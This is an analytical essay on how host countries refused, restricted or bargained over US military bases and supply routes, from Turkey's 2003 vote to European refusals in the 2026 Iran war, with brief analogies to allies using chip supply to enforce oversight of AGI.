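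Turkey's government allowed American engineers to survey the sites in January. On 6 February parliament let about 3,500 American personnel come for three months to upgrade bases and ports, at a reported cost of $200 million to $300 million. Under that permission American forces unloaded vehicles and trucked them to staging areas near the Iraqi border. By late February an army's equipment was in and around Turkey, but parliament had not yet agreed to admit the army itself.

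In return, the United States offered $6 billion, including $2 billion in military aid. Turkey could use the other $4 billion to back $24 billion of cheaper private loans, and an $8.5 billion bridge loan would cover it until the money arrived. The money depended on Turkey keeping to its programme with the International Monetary Fund. Turkey was coming out of its worst recession in more than fifty years. Turks put their losses from the first Gulf War at between $30 billion and $100 billion, and felt that nobody had compensated them. Turkey's opening demands reportedly ranged from $32 billion to $92 billion.

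The Turkish government also wanted guarantees about the Kurds. The Kurdistan Workers Party (PKK), a guerrilla group, had fought the Turkish state from 1984 to 1999 in a war that killed about 30,000 people. Turks feared that a second war in Iraq would produce an independent Kurdish state across the border and revive the rebellion. Under a tentative understanding, perhaps 40,000 Turkish troops would have held a buffer zone reaching about twelve miles into northern Iraq and coordinated with American forces through liaison officers.

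### How the government overplayed its hand

On 19 February, Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned the Turkish prime minister, Abdullah Gul, to urge him to conclude the agreement, but Gul chose to wait until after a religious holiday. Yasar Yakis, foreign minister during the talks, later explained that the government had delayed because it believed the Americans could not open a northern front without Turkey, and that longer negotiations would therefore strengthen its position. He called this a "very serious strategic mistake", because the Americans used the time to prepare other plans.

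Yakis had treated *w*, the cost of the best workaround in the bargaining test, as fixed, but every week of talks gave American planners a chance to reduce it. He was right that they badly wanted the northern front. Dozens of ships loaded with equipment were waiting off the Turkish coast. They could sail elsewhere, but their presence must have looked like proof that Washington had no alternative.

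The Americans misread the Turks just as badly. Edward Erickson, a retired American officer with close contacts in the Turkish army, spoke to Turkish generals in Ankara in early February. In *An Unforced Error*, Erickson (2025) recalls that all of them told him Turkey would never allow the invasion. He passed this on to the American defence attaché, who replied, "We're up to 13 billion dollars and they'll cave soon." The sum does not match the final offer, and Erickson was quoting from memory more than twenty years later. But the Washington Institute, a think tank, also warned before the vote that Washington had taken Turkish support for granted, although it predicted that parliament would probably approve.

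### The vote of 1 March

The government sent parliament a single motion to admit the American troops and send Turkish troops abroad. Parliament debated it in closed session on 1 March for nearly four hours. Deputies leaving the hall told reporters that it had passed. Forty minutes later, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, the speaker, Bulent Arinc, announced that it had failed. The motion received 264 votes in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstentions, but the constitution required a majority of the 533 deputies present, which was 267.

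Abstaining therefore had the same effect as voting no. If the 19 abstainers had stayed away, 514 deputies would have been present, the threshold would have dropped to 258, and the motion would have passed with six votes to spare.

The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) held 363 of the 550 seats, so about a hundred of its deputies failed to support the motion. Before the debate, the party's leaders had counted about 30 likely noes and 15 abstentions. They still let members vote as they liked, while the opposition voted against the motion as a bloc. The cabinet had unanimously sent the motion to parliament, but three ministers then voted against it.

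### Why a parliament could refuse what ministers had half promised

Under Article 92 of Turkey's constitution, foreign troops need parliament's permission, and the deployment must have international legitimacy. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former chief judge of the constitutional court, argued publicly that legitimacy required a new UN resolution authorising force, as there had been in 1991. His argument gave deputies who disliked the motion a respectable legal reason to oppose it.

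Their voters agreed with them. A Pew Research Center survey published in late 2002 found that 83 per cent of Turks opposed American use of Turkish bases against Iraq and 13 per cent supported it, and on the day of the vote more than 50,000 people protested outside parliament. Nobody with authority argued strongly for the motion. Recep Tayyip Erdogan led the AKP but was not yet prime minister or a member of parliament, because a court conviction had kept him out of the election. Gul, the prime minister, was reluctant about the war. The generals, whose opinion usually carried great weight, declined to endorse the motion when the National Security Council met on 28 February. A few days after the vote their chief, General Hilmi Ozkok, said the army had agreed with the motion all along.

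Some explanations put less weight on public anger. Wilson (2017), in the US Air War College paper *America's Base Network*, follows the political scientist Alexander Cooley in attributing the refusal to the rapid change in Turkey's parliament rather than to anti-Americanism. The AKP had come to power only in November, with many inexperienced deputies. The narrow result supports this view, since firmer party discipline could easily have produced three more votes. But enforcing discipline against the wishes of more than four-fifths of the public would have hurt the leadership politically later, which is probably one reason it did not try. *A comedy of errors*, from the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, blames American diplomacy as well. Powell did not visit Turkey in the months before the vote, whereas his predecessor James Baker had gone four times before the war of 1991.

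The parliament also made American pressure harder to apply. In 1973 Nixon sent Portugal's prime minister, Caetano, a threatening letter, and he gave way the same day without consulting anyone. In 2003 no single person could give way on Turkey's behalf. Losing aid would hurt the treasury and embarrass ministers, but an individual deputy would feel little of that and would face hostile voters at home for voting yes. The expected retaliation, *R*, could therefore be small for the people deciding even if it was large for the country. Washington was also in a poor position to punish a free vote. American officials were reportedly furious, but in public they accepted the result as an expression of Turkish democracy.

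A government can bargain by telling Washington that parliament will reject any offer below a certain level. Turkey's ministers could not do this well, because they did not know what their deputies would accept. Needing a parliamentary vote makes a government's threat to refuse more believable, but it also makes its consent less reliable. The Americans spent months negotiating an agreement that ministers could not get through parliament. Allies who withheld chips or data centres to enforce oversight of AGI would face both effects. If a parliament wrote the supply ban into law, Washington would find it hard to break the ban by threatening ministers. But the allies would also need to promise that supplies would resume once Washington complied, and Washington would trust that promise less if it depended on another vote.

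### The overflight vote and the substitute front

The United States at first hoped for a second vote. On the Monday after the first one, the Turkish stock market fell by 12.5 per cent, as DW's *Turkish Leadership Weighs Second Vote on U.S. Troops* reported, and Yakis said the resolution would return to parliament that week. It never did, because the party's leaders decided another defeat would be too damaging.

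By mid-March Washington wanted only Turkey's airspace. Gul, now foreign minister under Erdogan, tried to revive parts of the earlier bargain, but the Americans replied that NATO members normally granted overflight without asking for money. France and Germany, which opposed the war, had opened their airspace. On 20 March, the day after the war began, the Turkish parliament voted 332 to 202 to open eleven air corridors for six months. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Erdogan had ruled out any use of Turkish bases, even for refuelling.

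The government then kept the corridors closed for another day while it sought American agreement to Turkish troops entering northern Iraq. It opened them on 21 March without that agreement, and Turkey was the last NATO member to open its airspace. The Turkish general staff still kept American special forces out, as Jenkins describes, so their MC-130 transports flew through Iraqi air defences in the north instead. After antiaircraft fire damaged one so badly that it had to make an emergency landing at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, the Turks let the others cross.

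Overflight mattered because the Americans were now building a northern front from the air. On the night of 26 March, about a thousand paratroopers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade jumped onto an airfield at Bashur, in Kurdish territory. *Operation Northern Delay*, a US Army thesis (Robinson 2018), describes how the rest of the brigade landed by plane and transports then flew in a force of Abrams tanks, the first time anyone had delivered an armoured unit of this kind to a battle by air. The troops joined American special forces and Kurdish militia in pinning down the Iraqi units that faced the Kurdish region.

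This force was much smaller than the 62,000 troops in the original plan, and its few tanks could not have advanced on Baghdad as an armoured division might have. But it gave the United States a force in the north within a month of the vote. The paratroopers' planes crossed Turkey, and from early April Turkish trucks brought food, fuel and water to American units in northern Iraq. Turkey's decision to open its airspace therefore made it easier for the United States to work around its earlier refusal. If the airspace had stayed closed, the flights would have needed a longer or more dangerous route.

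### The 4th Infantry Division's detour

The force meant to come through Turkey was built around the 4th Infantry Division, one of the most modern in the army. Its soldiers had stayed in the United States while its tanks, guns and helicopters went to the Mediterranean. The Los Angeles Times' *Trained to the Hilt With Nowhere to Go* describes one of its artillery units trying and failing to borrow old howitzers from the Colorado National Guard for practice. The division had packed green camouflage for the north and now needed 33,400 desert uniforms.

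About 40 ships were due to start through the Suez Canal on 23 March and reach Kuwait between 30 March and 10 April, according to Fox News' *U.S. Gives Up on Using Turkish Bases*. As the first ships unloaded, the division's commander, General Raymond Odierno, told Space Daily that he needed another seven to fourteen days. Baghdad fell on 9 April, and the division's advance units crossed into southern Iraq four days later and met no resistance.

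General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, later said in an interview that some of this delay was deliberate (*Franks reveals war planning*, Lawrence Journal-World, 2003). He said Iraq had thirteen divisions in the north, two of them from the elite Republican Guard, and he wanted them to stay there. He kept the ships off Turkey long after he knew the division would not land, to leave Saddam unsure where the attack would come from.

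The ruse was possible because Turkish leaders were still talking about a second vote in early March, so Baghdad could not be certain that the northern route was closed. But the Congressional Research Service reports that Saddam moved infantry and Republican Guard units from the north to reinforce Baghdad and the south because he no longer faced a northern front. With thirteen divisions in the area, some could have moved while others stayed, so both accounts may be partly true. Any deception must have ended soon after the press reported, in the first days of the war, that the ships were leaving. Franks also had an obvious interest in presenting the failed plan as a clever ruse.

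If his account is right, Turkey was responsible for only part of the division's absence. The ships took roughly seven to eighteen days to reach Kuwait. If they had left on 2 March, the day after the vote, they would have arrived between about 9 and 20 March. With Odierno's one or two weeks of preparation, the division would have been ready by 3 April at the latest, before the fall of Baghdad. This assumes that Kuwait's ports could have handled the cargo while also supplying the rest of the invasion, which is doubtful.

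### Whether the missing front made the war worse

During the fighting, American officials thought Turkey's refusal had set back the campaign. On 27 March Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told a House committee that the war would have been closer to its end if the United States had had an armoured force in the north. According to the Middle East Forum, many officers privately blamed the Turkish vote for the deaths of American soldiers, since Iraqi forces could concentrate against a single advance. However, Hosmer (2007) notes in *Why the Iraqi resistance to the coalition invasion was so weak*, a RAND study, that the invaders brought down the regime in less than three weeks with relatively few casualties. A northern front could have saved some lives and perhaps some days, but it could not have shortened such a brief campaign by much.

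Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, later made a much larger claim. When a television interviewer asked him in March 2005 for the greatest mistake of the war, he named the failure to bring the 4th Infantry Division in through Turkey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Chief Reflects on Invasion Regrets*. Had the division come that way, he said, far fewer members of Saddam's regime would have escaped and the insurgency would have been less intense. CBS News' *Rumsfeld Rues Turkish Obstruction* adds his explanation that by the time American forces took Baghdad from the south, much of Iraq's military and intelligence services had dispersed into the cities farther north.

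Rumsfeld's answer has some merit, though it also placed the war's greatest mistake outside his own department. A heavy division coming from the north would have passed through or near the towns where many of these men went. But by Erickson's account, the same division was occupying that area by mid-April, from Tikrit, in Saddam's home region, to Baqubah and beyond Kirkuk. The refusal therefore delayed its arrival by only a few weeks, and the insurgency went on for years. In May 2003 the American occupation authority also dissolved the Iraqi army, which put hundreds of thousands of armed men out of work. The delay could have let some organisers escape, but it is unlikely to have mattered as much as what the United States did once it controlled the country.

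### What Turkey lost and gained

Turkey lost the $6 billion package. On 24 March, three days after Turkey opened its airspace, President Bush asked Congress for $1 billion instead, which Turkey could turn into loans of up to $8.5 billion. The administration said the money was to offset war damage "regardless of its level of cooperation", but the money would be withheld if Turkey sent troops into northern Iraq on its own. A House amendment to remove the aid failed. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, attributes the grant partly to aggressive lobbying led by Bob Livingston, a former Republican congressman whose firm worked for Turkey.

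Turkey's financial punishment was therefore mostly the loss of an offer it had declined. The United States took away little that Turkey already had. The war also did not bring the economic disaster that Turks had predicted. The opposition leader had warned that cooperating with the invasion would cost $10 billion in tourism, but tourist revenue rose by almost a third in 2004, to $15.9 billion. This does not show that the warning was wrong, because Turkey had refused the troops.

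Turkey lost more in northern Iraq. Without a Turkish route, the Americans relied on the Kurdish militias, the partners Ankara least wanted them to have. On 10 April Kurdish fighters entered Kirkuk, an oil city that Turkey had hoped to keep out of Kurdish hands. Powell promised that American troops would take control there, and Turkey sent a few military observers. It had given up the agreed buffer zone, and with it the chance to have tens of thousands of soldiers in the area.

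Relations between the two armies also suffered. On 4 July 2003 American soldiers in the Kurdish city of Sulaymaniyah detained and hooded a group of Turkish special forces soldiers. Erickson, by then Odierno's political adviser, says Odierno approved the raid and describes it as a trap that the Kurdish leader Jalal Talabani set to embarrass Turkey. He thinks Odierno distrusted the Turks partly because their refusal had kept his division out of the invasion. In October the Turkish parliament voted to send peacekeepers to Iraq, as Washington wanted, but Washington withdrew the invitation after Paul Bremer, the American administrator in Baghdad, objected.

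General Ozkok had foreseen much of this. In his statement after the March vote, he argued that Turkey could not prevent the war and would suffer the same damage without compensation if it stayed out. His reasoning about Turkey's interests in Iraq was sound, but it left out what Turkey gained. Turkey stayed out of the invasion, so its soldiers did not fight in Iraq's cities, and its parliament did what most of its citizens wanted. The deputies who voted no may have valued those things above a buffer zone.

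### Kuwait's consent

Twelve days into the war, Knights (2003) wrote in *Basing Restrictions Shape Concept and Conduct of War*, an analysis for the Washington Institute, that the states around Iraq, apart from Kuwait, had learned that they could not stop American operations by restricting bases. They could only make them "longer, more difficult, and more costly". Without Kuwait, the invasion could not have included a credible ground force.

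By then the main hosts had settled on very different terms:

| Host | Allowed | Refused or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Ground invasion, combat aircraft, overflight | Little or nothing |
| Oman | Combat aircraft, overflight | Little or nothing |
| Qatar | Full use of Al Udeid air base | Little or nothing |
| United Arab Emirates | Reconnaissance aircraft | Combat aircraft |
| Saudi Arabia | Command centre, tankers, surveillance and rescue aircraft, aircraft that attack air defences | Ground invasion, other strike aircraft |
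| Turkey | Overflight from 21 March | Ground invasion, attacks and refuelling from its bases |

The restrictions affected more than the northern front. Saudi Arabia closed its ports to the invasion force, which slowed the force's supplies because Dammam has 39 deepwater berths and Kuwait's container terminal has only 21. An advance from Saudi Arabia could also have avoided the cities along the Euphrates where Iraqi resistance was strongest. Kuwait took in as many aircraft as it could, and its airspace became dangerously crowded. An American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. Other aircraft had to fly from carriers or distant bases, so they flew fewer missions and needed more tankers until American forces captured Iraqi airfields and began using them.

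Knights was writing before Baghdad fell, but the outcome supports him. His exception for Kuwait is as important as his rule, because Turkey could not stop the war once Kuwait had agreed to it. A Kuwaiti refusal would have left the Americans without a land route unless another neighbour changed its mind. Kuwait was also the least likely to refuse, since Iraq had invaded and annexed it in 1990. General John Jumper, who commanded American air forces in Europe, told the Air & Space Forces Association's magazine in 1998 that the more threatened a host feels, "the quicker the access comes". This was true of Kuwait in 2003, but the Saudis had also felt threatened in 1998, and for that reason they refused to help with a strike that would have left Saddam in power next door.

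## Closed bases and supply routes after 2001, and what comparative studies found

Turkey's vote in 2003 complicated a campaign that was over in weeks, but the war in Afghanistan lasted almost twenty years. Afghanistan has no coast, so the United States needed other countries' consent for almost everything it sent there. Over the course of the war, hosts had many chances to withdraw that consent or demand more in return, and Washington had time to find substitutes.

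### Uzbekistan closes Karshi-Khanabad

In October 2001 Uzbekistan agreed to let American forces use Karshi-Khanabad, an air base in the south of the country, for operations in Afghanistan. Relations worsened in May 2005, when Uzbek troops killed hundreds of people after an uprising in Andijan and Washington criticised the government. On 5 July the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes Russia, China and Uzbekistan, called on the American-led coalition to set a date for leaving its Central Asian bases.

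On 29 July 2005, Uzbekistan gave the United States notice to leave the Karshi-Khanabad air base. The Americans had 180 days to remove about 800 personnel, and the 2001 agreement entitled Uzbekistan to end the arrangement (Garamone, 2005, *Uzbeks ask U.S. to leave Karshi-Khanabad*). In September, President Islam Karimov declared an end to all security cooperation with the United States in the war on terror, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Understanding the Impact of the K2 Closure*.

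The eviction did not stop the war in Afghanistan. American forces had left the Uzbek base by late November, two months before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Uzbekistan's Closure of the Airbase at Karshi-Khanabad* (2006). They already had another air base in neighbouring Kyrgyzstan. Officials there had assured Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, during a visit a few days before the notice, that the United States could keep it for as long as it needed, RFE/RL's *Central Asia* (2005) reported. Karimov may not have minded that the war continued, since the eviction still achieved his aim if he mainly wanted to be rid of American influence after Andijan.

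### Manas and the price of staying

The Kyrgyz base was at Manas International Airport, near the capital, Bishkek. In October 2005, while the Americans were still leaving Uzbekistan, President Kurmanbek Bakiyev told them to pay much more or leave. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (2009), the rent rose in July 2006 from $2 million to $17.4 million a year, and Washington promised $150 million in various forms of assistance over the next year.

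Bakiyev then found another source of money in Russia. On 3 February 2009, during a visit to Moscow, he announced that he would close the base. During the same visit, Russia promised $1.7 billion for a dam and power station and $450 million for the Kyrgyz budget, and agreed to cancel a $180 million debt in exchange for some properties. Most Russian and Kyrgyz officials denied that the money depended on the closure. The Kyrgyz parliament approved the closure on 19 February, which gave the Americans until late August to leave. President Obama had just ordered up to 17,000 more troops to Afghanistan.

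Robert Gates, then defense secretary, said that Manas was important but "not irreplaceable". In 2008 its tankers had flown about a fifth of all refuelling missions over Afghanistan, and more than 170,000 troops had passed through. American officials considered splitting its work among several places, but in June 2009 they agreed to pay more to stay. The rent rose by $42.6 million a year to $60 million, or about $350 for each soldier who had passed through in 2008. Washington also pledged some $117 million for airport improvements, economic development and work against drugs and terrorism. The administration had already obtained or requested that money from Congress, so only the rent increase was new.

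Besides money, Kyrgyzstan gained a new agreement that came up for renewal every year and reportedly put stricter conditions on American personnel. It covered only people and non-lethal cargo, whereas the earlier agreement had also allowed weapons.

Crowds overthrew Bakiyev in April 2010. Some analysts attribute his fall partly to Russian pressure, and others to a struggle within the elite over income from the base. His successors ended the agreement, and the last Americans left in 2014, when a base in Romania took over the transit work. By then, most American troops were leaving Afghanistan, so Kyrgyzstan gave up a base that was already losing its value.

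### Pakistan closes the road

On 26 November 2011, American aircraft attacked two Pakistani border posts at Salala and killed 24 soldiers. Pakistan closed its roads to NATO supplies the same day. It also ordered the Americans out of Shamsi, an airfield they had used for drones, but left its airspace open to supply flights.

Trucks from the port of Karachi had once carried most of the coalition's supplies. After militants began attacking the convoys, the United States opened a second route in 2009, the Northern Distribution Network, which ran by rail, road and ferry from European ports through Russia or the Caucasus and then Central Asia. By late 2011 less than a third of supplies came through Pakistan. But the new route made the United States more dependent on Russia, which, as the Congressional Research Service had pointed out in 2009, offered transit only for non-lethal goods and could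 withdraw it at any time.

In June 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told senators that the closure was costing about $100 million a month. At that rate, the seven-month closure cost roughly $700 million. The United States was then spending more than $100 billion a year on the war, so the closure added only about 1 per cent to the cost. The closure also made it harder to bring equipment home, a problem that would have grown as the withdrawal went on.

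In April 2012 Pakistan's parliament demanded an unconditional apology and an end to American drone strikes. Pakistani officials also reportedly wanted about $5,000 per truck, up from about $250. On 3 July Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the United States was sorry for the Pakistani military's losses, and Pakistan reopened the roads without a new transit fee. Pakistan's terms barred the trucks from carrying weapons into Afghanistan, except those for Afghan forces. Washington then released more than $1 billion in military reimbursements it had withheld.

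Pakistan obtained an expression of regret and money it was already claiming, but the drone strikes, the American policy it most objected to, continued. American retaliation partly explains why. The United States withheld more in reimbursements than the entire detour cost it, and Pakistan needed the money more.

### Incirlik and the war on Islamic State

In 2014 the United States began bombing Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Incirlik air base, in southern Turkey, was much closer to the targets in Syria than the Gulf bases. But the two governments negotiated for nearly a year before Turkey opened the base for strikes in 2015, according to Aaron Stein of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

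Turkey and the United States disagreed about whom to fight. Turkey's main concern was the PKK, the Kurdish guerrilla group, while the United States was working with the PKK's Syrian branch, the YPG, against Islamic State. Turkey had also worried about the Kurds in the 1990s. In late 1997 it twice refused, as it had in 1996, to let aircraft at Incirlik strike Iraq, partly because a weaker Iraqi government might strengthen the Iraqi Kurds. After the attacks of September 2001, it quickly opened Incirlik to support the war in Afghanistan, where no Kurdish interest was at stake.

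The delay in 2014 and 2015 made flights longer, but the bombing went ahead from other bases and carriers. The United States also kept supporting the YPG after Incirlik opened. Stein concluded that Washington should use its Turkish bases for NATO business and develop other options for the Middle East. Congress had by then set aside $143 million to improve Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, at least twice as much as for any other air base abroad. The US Air Force later used the Jordanian base in the war on Iran.

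### What 1,126 requests show

Cases like these are memorable partly because they caused trouble. To find out how typical they were, Pettyjohn and Kavanagh searched Air Force histories, declassified documents and press reports for formal American requests to use another country's territory or airspace in a particular operation. They excluded routine exercises and counted a host country again whenever it changed its answer during an operation. Their list covers 402 operations between 1945 and 2013.

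| Type of operation | Requests | Granted in full | Restricted | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,126 | 1,014 (90%) | 57 (5%) | 55 (5%) |
| Major combat | 124 | 96 (77%) | 18 (15%) | 10 (8%) |
| Limited strikes | 33 | 18 (55%) | 4 (12%) | 11 (33%) |

Hosts almost always agreed to humanitarian missions such as disaster relief. They most often refused limited punitive strikes, which Pettyjohn and Kavanagh attribute to fear of revenge. European governments had feared the same from Qaddafi in 1986. Countries bordering the target were also less willing to help. A country's democracy score had no significant effect on whether it agreed.

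According to their statistical appendix, combat and strike operations were only 3 per cent "as likely" as relief missions to get full access. This figure compares odds, not probabilities, so it does not mean that nearly all combat requests were refused. If 99 of 100 relief requests succeed, the odds are 99 to 1. Three per cent of that is about 3 to 1, a success rate of 75 per cent, which is close to the combined 73 per cent for the two combat categories in the table.

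The type of relationship mattered too. Hosts that mainly wanted payment granted full access 81 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for countries with no American presence. The study's "enduring partners" granted it 97 per cent of the time, but they are defined as hosts that kept American forces after the original threat or payment had gone, so the category partly selects countries that had already proved reliable. Spain, one of these partners, refused to let its bases be used for the Iran war in 2026.

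The trend over time is also uncertain. The main text concludes that the United States found it harder to get access during the Cold War than afterward, but a sentence in the appendix states the opposite.

#### Requests that nobody made

Refusals are recorded only when the United States makes a request. In 1964 the State Department stopped the Air Force from asking Libya for the use of Wheelus, so the case was not counted as a refusal. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found several such cases and judged them fairly rare, though they acknowledge that their success rate for requests is probably somewhat too high.

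This bias mainly affects the approval rate for limited strikes. If American officials had dropped ten strike requests because they rightly expected a refusal, adding those ten would lower the overall approval rate only from 90 to 89 per cent, but the rate for limited strikes would fall from 55 to 42 per cent. Histories usually mention overflight when it caused a problem and often omit it when it went smoothly, so some easy approvals are missing too, which biases the rates downward. Leaving overflight out did not significantly change the results.

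The count also weights every request equally. Turkey's refusal of an invasion force in 2003 and a refusal to let one transport plane land would each be recorded as one denial. The 90 per cent is therefore only a measure of how often hosts agreed, and doesn't capture how much the refusals hindered the United States.

### Why some base agreements last

Domestic politics has more influence on whether a host keeps a base in peacetime. According to Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's summary, Alexander Cooley's *Base Politics* (2008) argues that established democracies are the most dependable hosts and countries becoming democratic are the least. In a new democracy, politicians can win votes by attacking an agreement that a dictator signed, and new parliaments and courts want to assert their authority over it. In an established democracy, elected leaders have approved the agreement, officials manage it routinely,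 and strong parties restrain candidates from campaigning against it.

Greece went through both stages. After military rule ended in 1974, American bases dominated its relations with Washington for nearly a decade, because many Greeks believed the United States had backed the junta. By 1989 Constantine Mitsotakis could campaign on keeping the base agreement and win.

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh accept most of this but rank dictatorships as the least reliable hosts, because a dictator can cancel an agreement without warning and his successor may cancel it to distance himself from the old regime. For 1950 to 2014, they count 17 evictions, 57 new restrictions and 38 increases in what Washington had to pay. Their table of example countries includes twelve complete evictions, six by dictatorships, four by democratising states and two by established democracies. These numbers are too small to settle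 the ranking, especially without figures for how many bases each group hosted and for how long. Cooley's case studies show more clearly how a change of regime turns a base into an election issue, but not how often this happens.

Uzbekistan fits the amended ranking, while Kyrgyzstan provides some evidence for each side. Bakiyev threatened to close the base at Manas but kept it open in return for more money, and the more democratic governments that followed him closed it.

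### Keeping each bargain separate

Bakiyev made his first demand less than three months after Uzbekistan's notice. Cooley and Nexon (2013), in *The Empire Will Compensate You*, offer a way to understand such links by comparing the American base network to an empire in which a central power makes separate, unequal deals with each outlying country. The arrangement works best for the centre if the outlying countries know little about one another's terms and the centre can justify its presence differently to different audiences. But news now travels quickly and protest movements against bases cooperate across borders, so the deals are harder to keep separate. Their case studies of Central Asia and of Iraq after 2003 illustrate this process but do not measure its size.

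Frank Nash, who reviewed overseas bases for President Eisenhower in 1957, warned that paying one host more would lead others to demand the same. *Manas* (2009), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, suggests that this is one reason the United States officially pays no rent and instead gives hosts supposedly unrelated aid, which makes it harder for other hosts to learn the price.

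In the bargaining test, this raises *c*, the cost of a concession to Washington. If an extra $40 million for one host leads four others to demand and get the same, the concession costs $200 million in total, and Washington should prefer any workaround cheaper than that. An ally asking for a right to inspect an American AI project would have the same difficulty, because other allies would probably ask for it too.

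However, Manas became harder to replace once Uzbekistan closed the US base there, and that alone would have justified a higher price. The timing of Bakiyev's demand therefore does not prove that he was copying anyone.

### Spreading the options in advance

The Air Force had been looking for ways to depend less on any one host even before the war in Afghanistan. *A Global Access Strategy for the U.S. Air Force* (Shlapak, Stillion and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study mostly completed in 1999, called access "a portfolio to be managed". It recommended keeping the existing bases in Europe and Asia, developing longer-range weapons and storing supplies at five hubs, rather than relying on a single solution such as one trusted ally in each region or long flights from American soil. Three of the hubs would be on American territory, in Alaska, Puerto Rico and Guam. The other two would be in Britain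 and on British-administered Diego Garcia, so the hubs would need the consent of only one foreign government, Britain's.

They also estimated that, with modest increases in fighter crews and tankers, a force based 1,000 to 1,500 nautical miles from its targets could be about as effective as one based 500 miles away. Washington can pay for those crews and tankers before any host refuses, which lowers *w*, the cost of the best workaround. The northern supply route and the improvements in Jordan did the same. In 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing its bases in the Gulf.

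Spreading bases across several countries protects Washington well against one host's greed or grievance, but much less against an objection that most hosts share. In Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's data, hosts denied a third of requests for limited strikes. If a strike needed only one of three hosts, and each decided independently at that rate, all three would refuse only about one time in 27. But in 1996 Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Jordan all refused to support strikes on Iraq, for much the same reason.

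## European refusals in the Iran war of 2026

Few European governments welcomed the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran in 2026, but they did not respond jointly. Spain closed its bases and airspace to aircraft involved in the war, Italy turned away some aircraft, and Britain tried to distinguish defensive operations from offensive ones. Germany took in tanker aircraft that had left Spain.

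The war began on 28 February with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in June, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), and began a planned two months of negotiations, according to AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026). But the fighting picked up again in July. Turse's *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (2026) reported that by early October Iran had attacked more than 15 bases across the Middle East and the official American toll was 19 dead and close to 900 wounded. Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). In early December the two sides were still exchanging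 strikes, though less intensely than at first, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister offered to return to diplomacy if Washington met seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*.

Three allies' refusals are well documented:

| Ally | What it refused | Ground it gave | What happened later |
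|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Two shared bases, Rota and Morón, and its airspace | The 1988 base agreement and the UN Charter | The prime minister behind the ban lost an election on 29 November |
| Italy | A stopover at Sigonella, in Sicily | Parliament had to approve it, and there was no time | The government said it would keep deciding case by case |
| Britain | Its bases for the opening attack | It would support only "defensive" operations | It allowed those within days and widened them in March |

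### Spain and the 1988 agreement

José Manuel Albares, Spain's foreign minister, announced on 1 March, the second day of the war, that American forces could not use the bases at Rota and Morón for the offensive. According to Brussels Signal (2026), his reasons were that the base agreement with Washington did not cover the offensive and that the offensive did not comply with the United Nations Charter.

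Spain has had this much control over the bases only since the 1980s. Under pacts that Franco's dictatorship signed in 1953, they were enclaves under "quasi-feudal U.S. control", according to a commentary in Agenda Pública (2026) that defends the refusal. The 1988 agreement made them Spanish bases that both countries use. The United States had planned the attack with Israel and had not consulted NATO, so Madrid held that Article 2 of the agreement, which Ara quotes, required its prior authorisation. The government could therefore refuse by withholding authorisation, without cancelling a permission or breaking a promise.

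In April Albares went further, saying that under the agreement any use of the bases "must always be in accordance with the Charter", according to González (2026), in *Albares asserts that “neither side” is considering a US withdrawal*. If he is right, a Spanish government that considered the war illegal could not authorise the use of the bases for it.

Reuters' *US aircraft leave Spain after government says bases cannot be used* (2026) reported from flight-tracking maps that fifteen American aircraft left the bases at Rota and Morón in the first days of the war. Most were tankers, which Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, said had been permanently stationed there. ARY News' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* reported that nine of the aircraft flew from Morón towards Germany and two from Rota towards southern France. Four more left Rota.

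American aircraft had already used both bases heavily in the weeks before the war, as the United States moved air power towards the Middle East. The refusal came when the bombing started, too late to hinder the build-up.

On 30 March Robles said that Spain's airspace was also closed to aircraft taking part in the war. News reports treated this as a new step, but The Aviationist, a military aviation website, interpreted it as confirming an existing policy. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had just told parliament that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with the war, including those for refuelling aircraft. The main new thing about Robles's announcement was probably how public it was.

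The ban exempted aircraft in an emergency and flights unrelated to the war, although it was unclear how Spain would identify the latter. Spanish air traffic controllers still talked to American bombers, including B-2s flying directly from Missouri to strike Iran. The controllers are responsible for a zone that extends beyond Spain's airspace and includes the Strait of Gibraltar, where the law of the sea gives aircraft a right of passage. Staying silent would not have stopped the bombers and would have endangered other aircraft nearby.

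### Italy's missing vote

In late March Italy refused to let American military aircraft bound for the Middle East stop at Sigonella, an air base in Sicily that the United States uses under a standing agreement. An Italian newspaper reported that the request arrived when the aircraft were already in the air (Kington, 2026, *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*). *'European Hunger Games'* (Cook, 2026) identifies the aircraft as bombers and says the Americans reportedly failed to ask permission.

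Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, had told parliament earlier that month that the agreements, which go back to 1954, let the government approve logistics and other operations that do not involve bombing. Any other use "depends on parliament". A government source told Kington that Italy turned the aircraft away because parliament could not vote while they were on their way.

This allowed Meloni to refuse without condemning the mission. Most Italian voters opposed the war, and she had called the attack "outside the perimeter of international law", but she had also presented herself as one of President Trump's most dependable friends in Europe. A vote would have angered either the voters or Trump, depending on the result. Unlike Turkey's government in 2003, she never had to risk one, and her office could insist that relations with Washington were solid.

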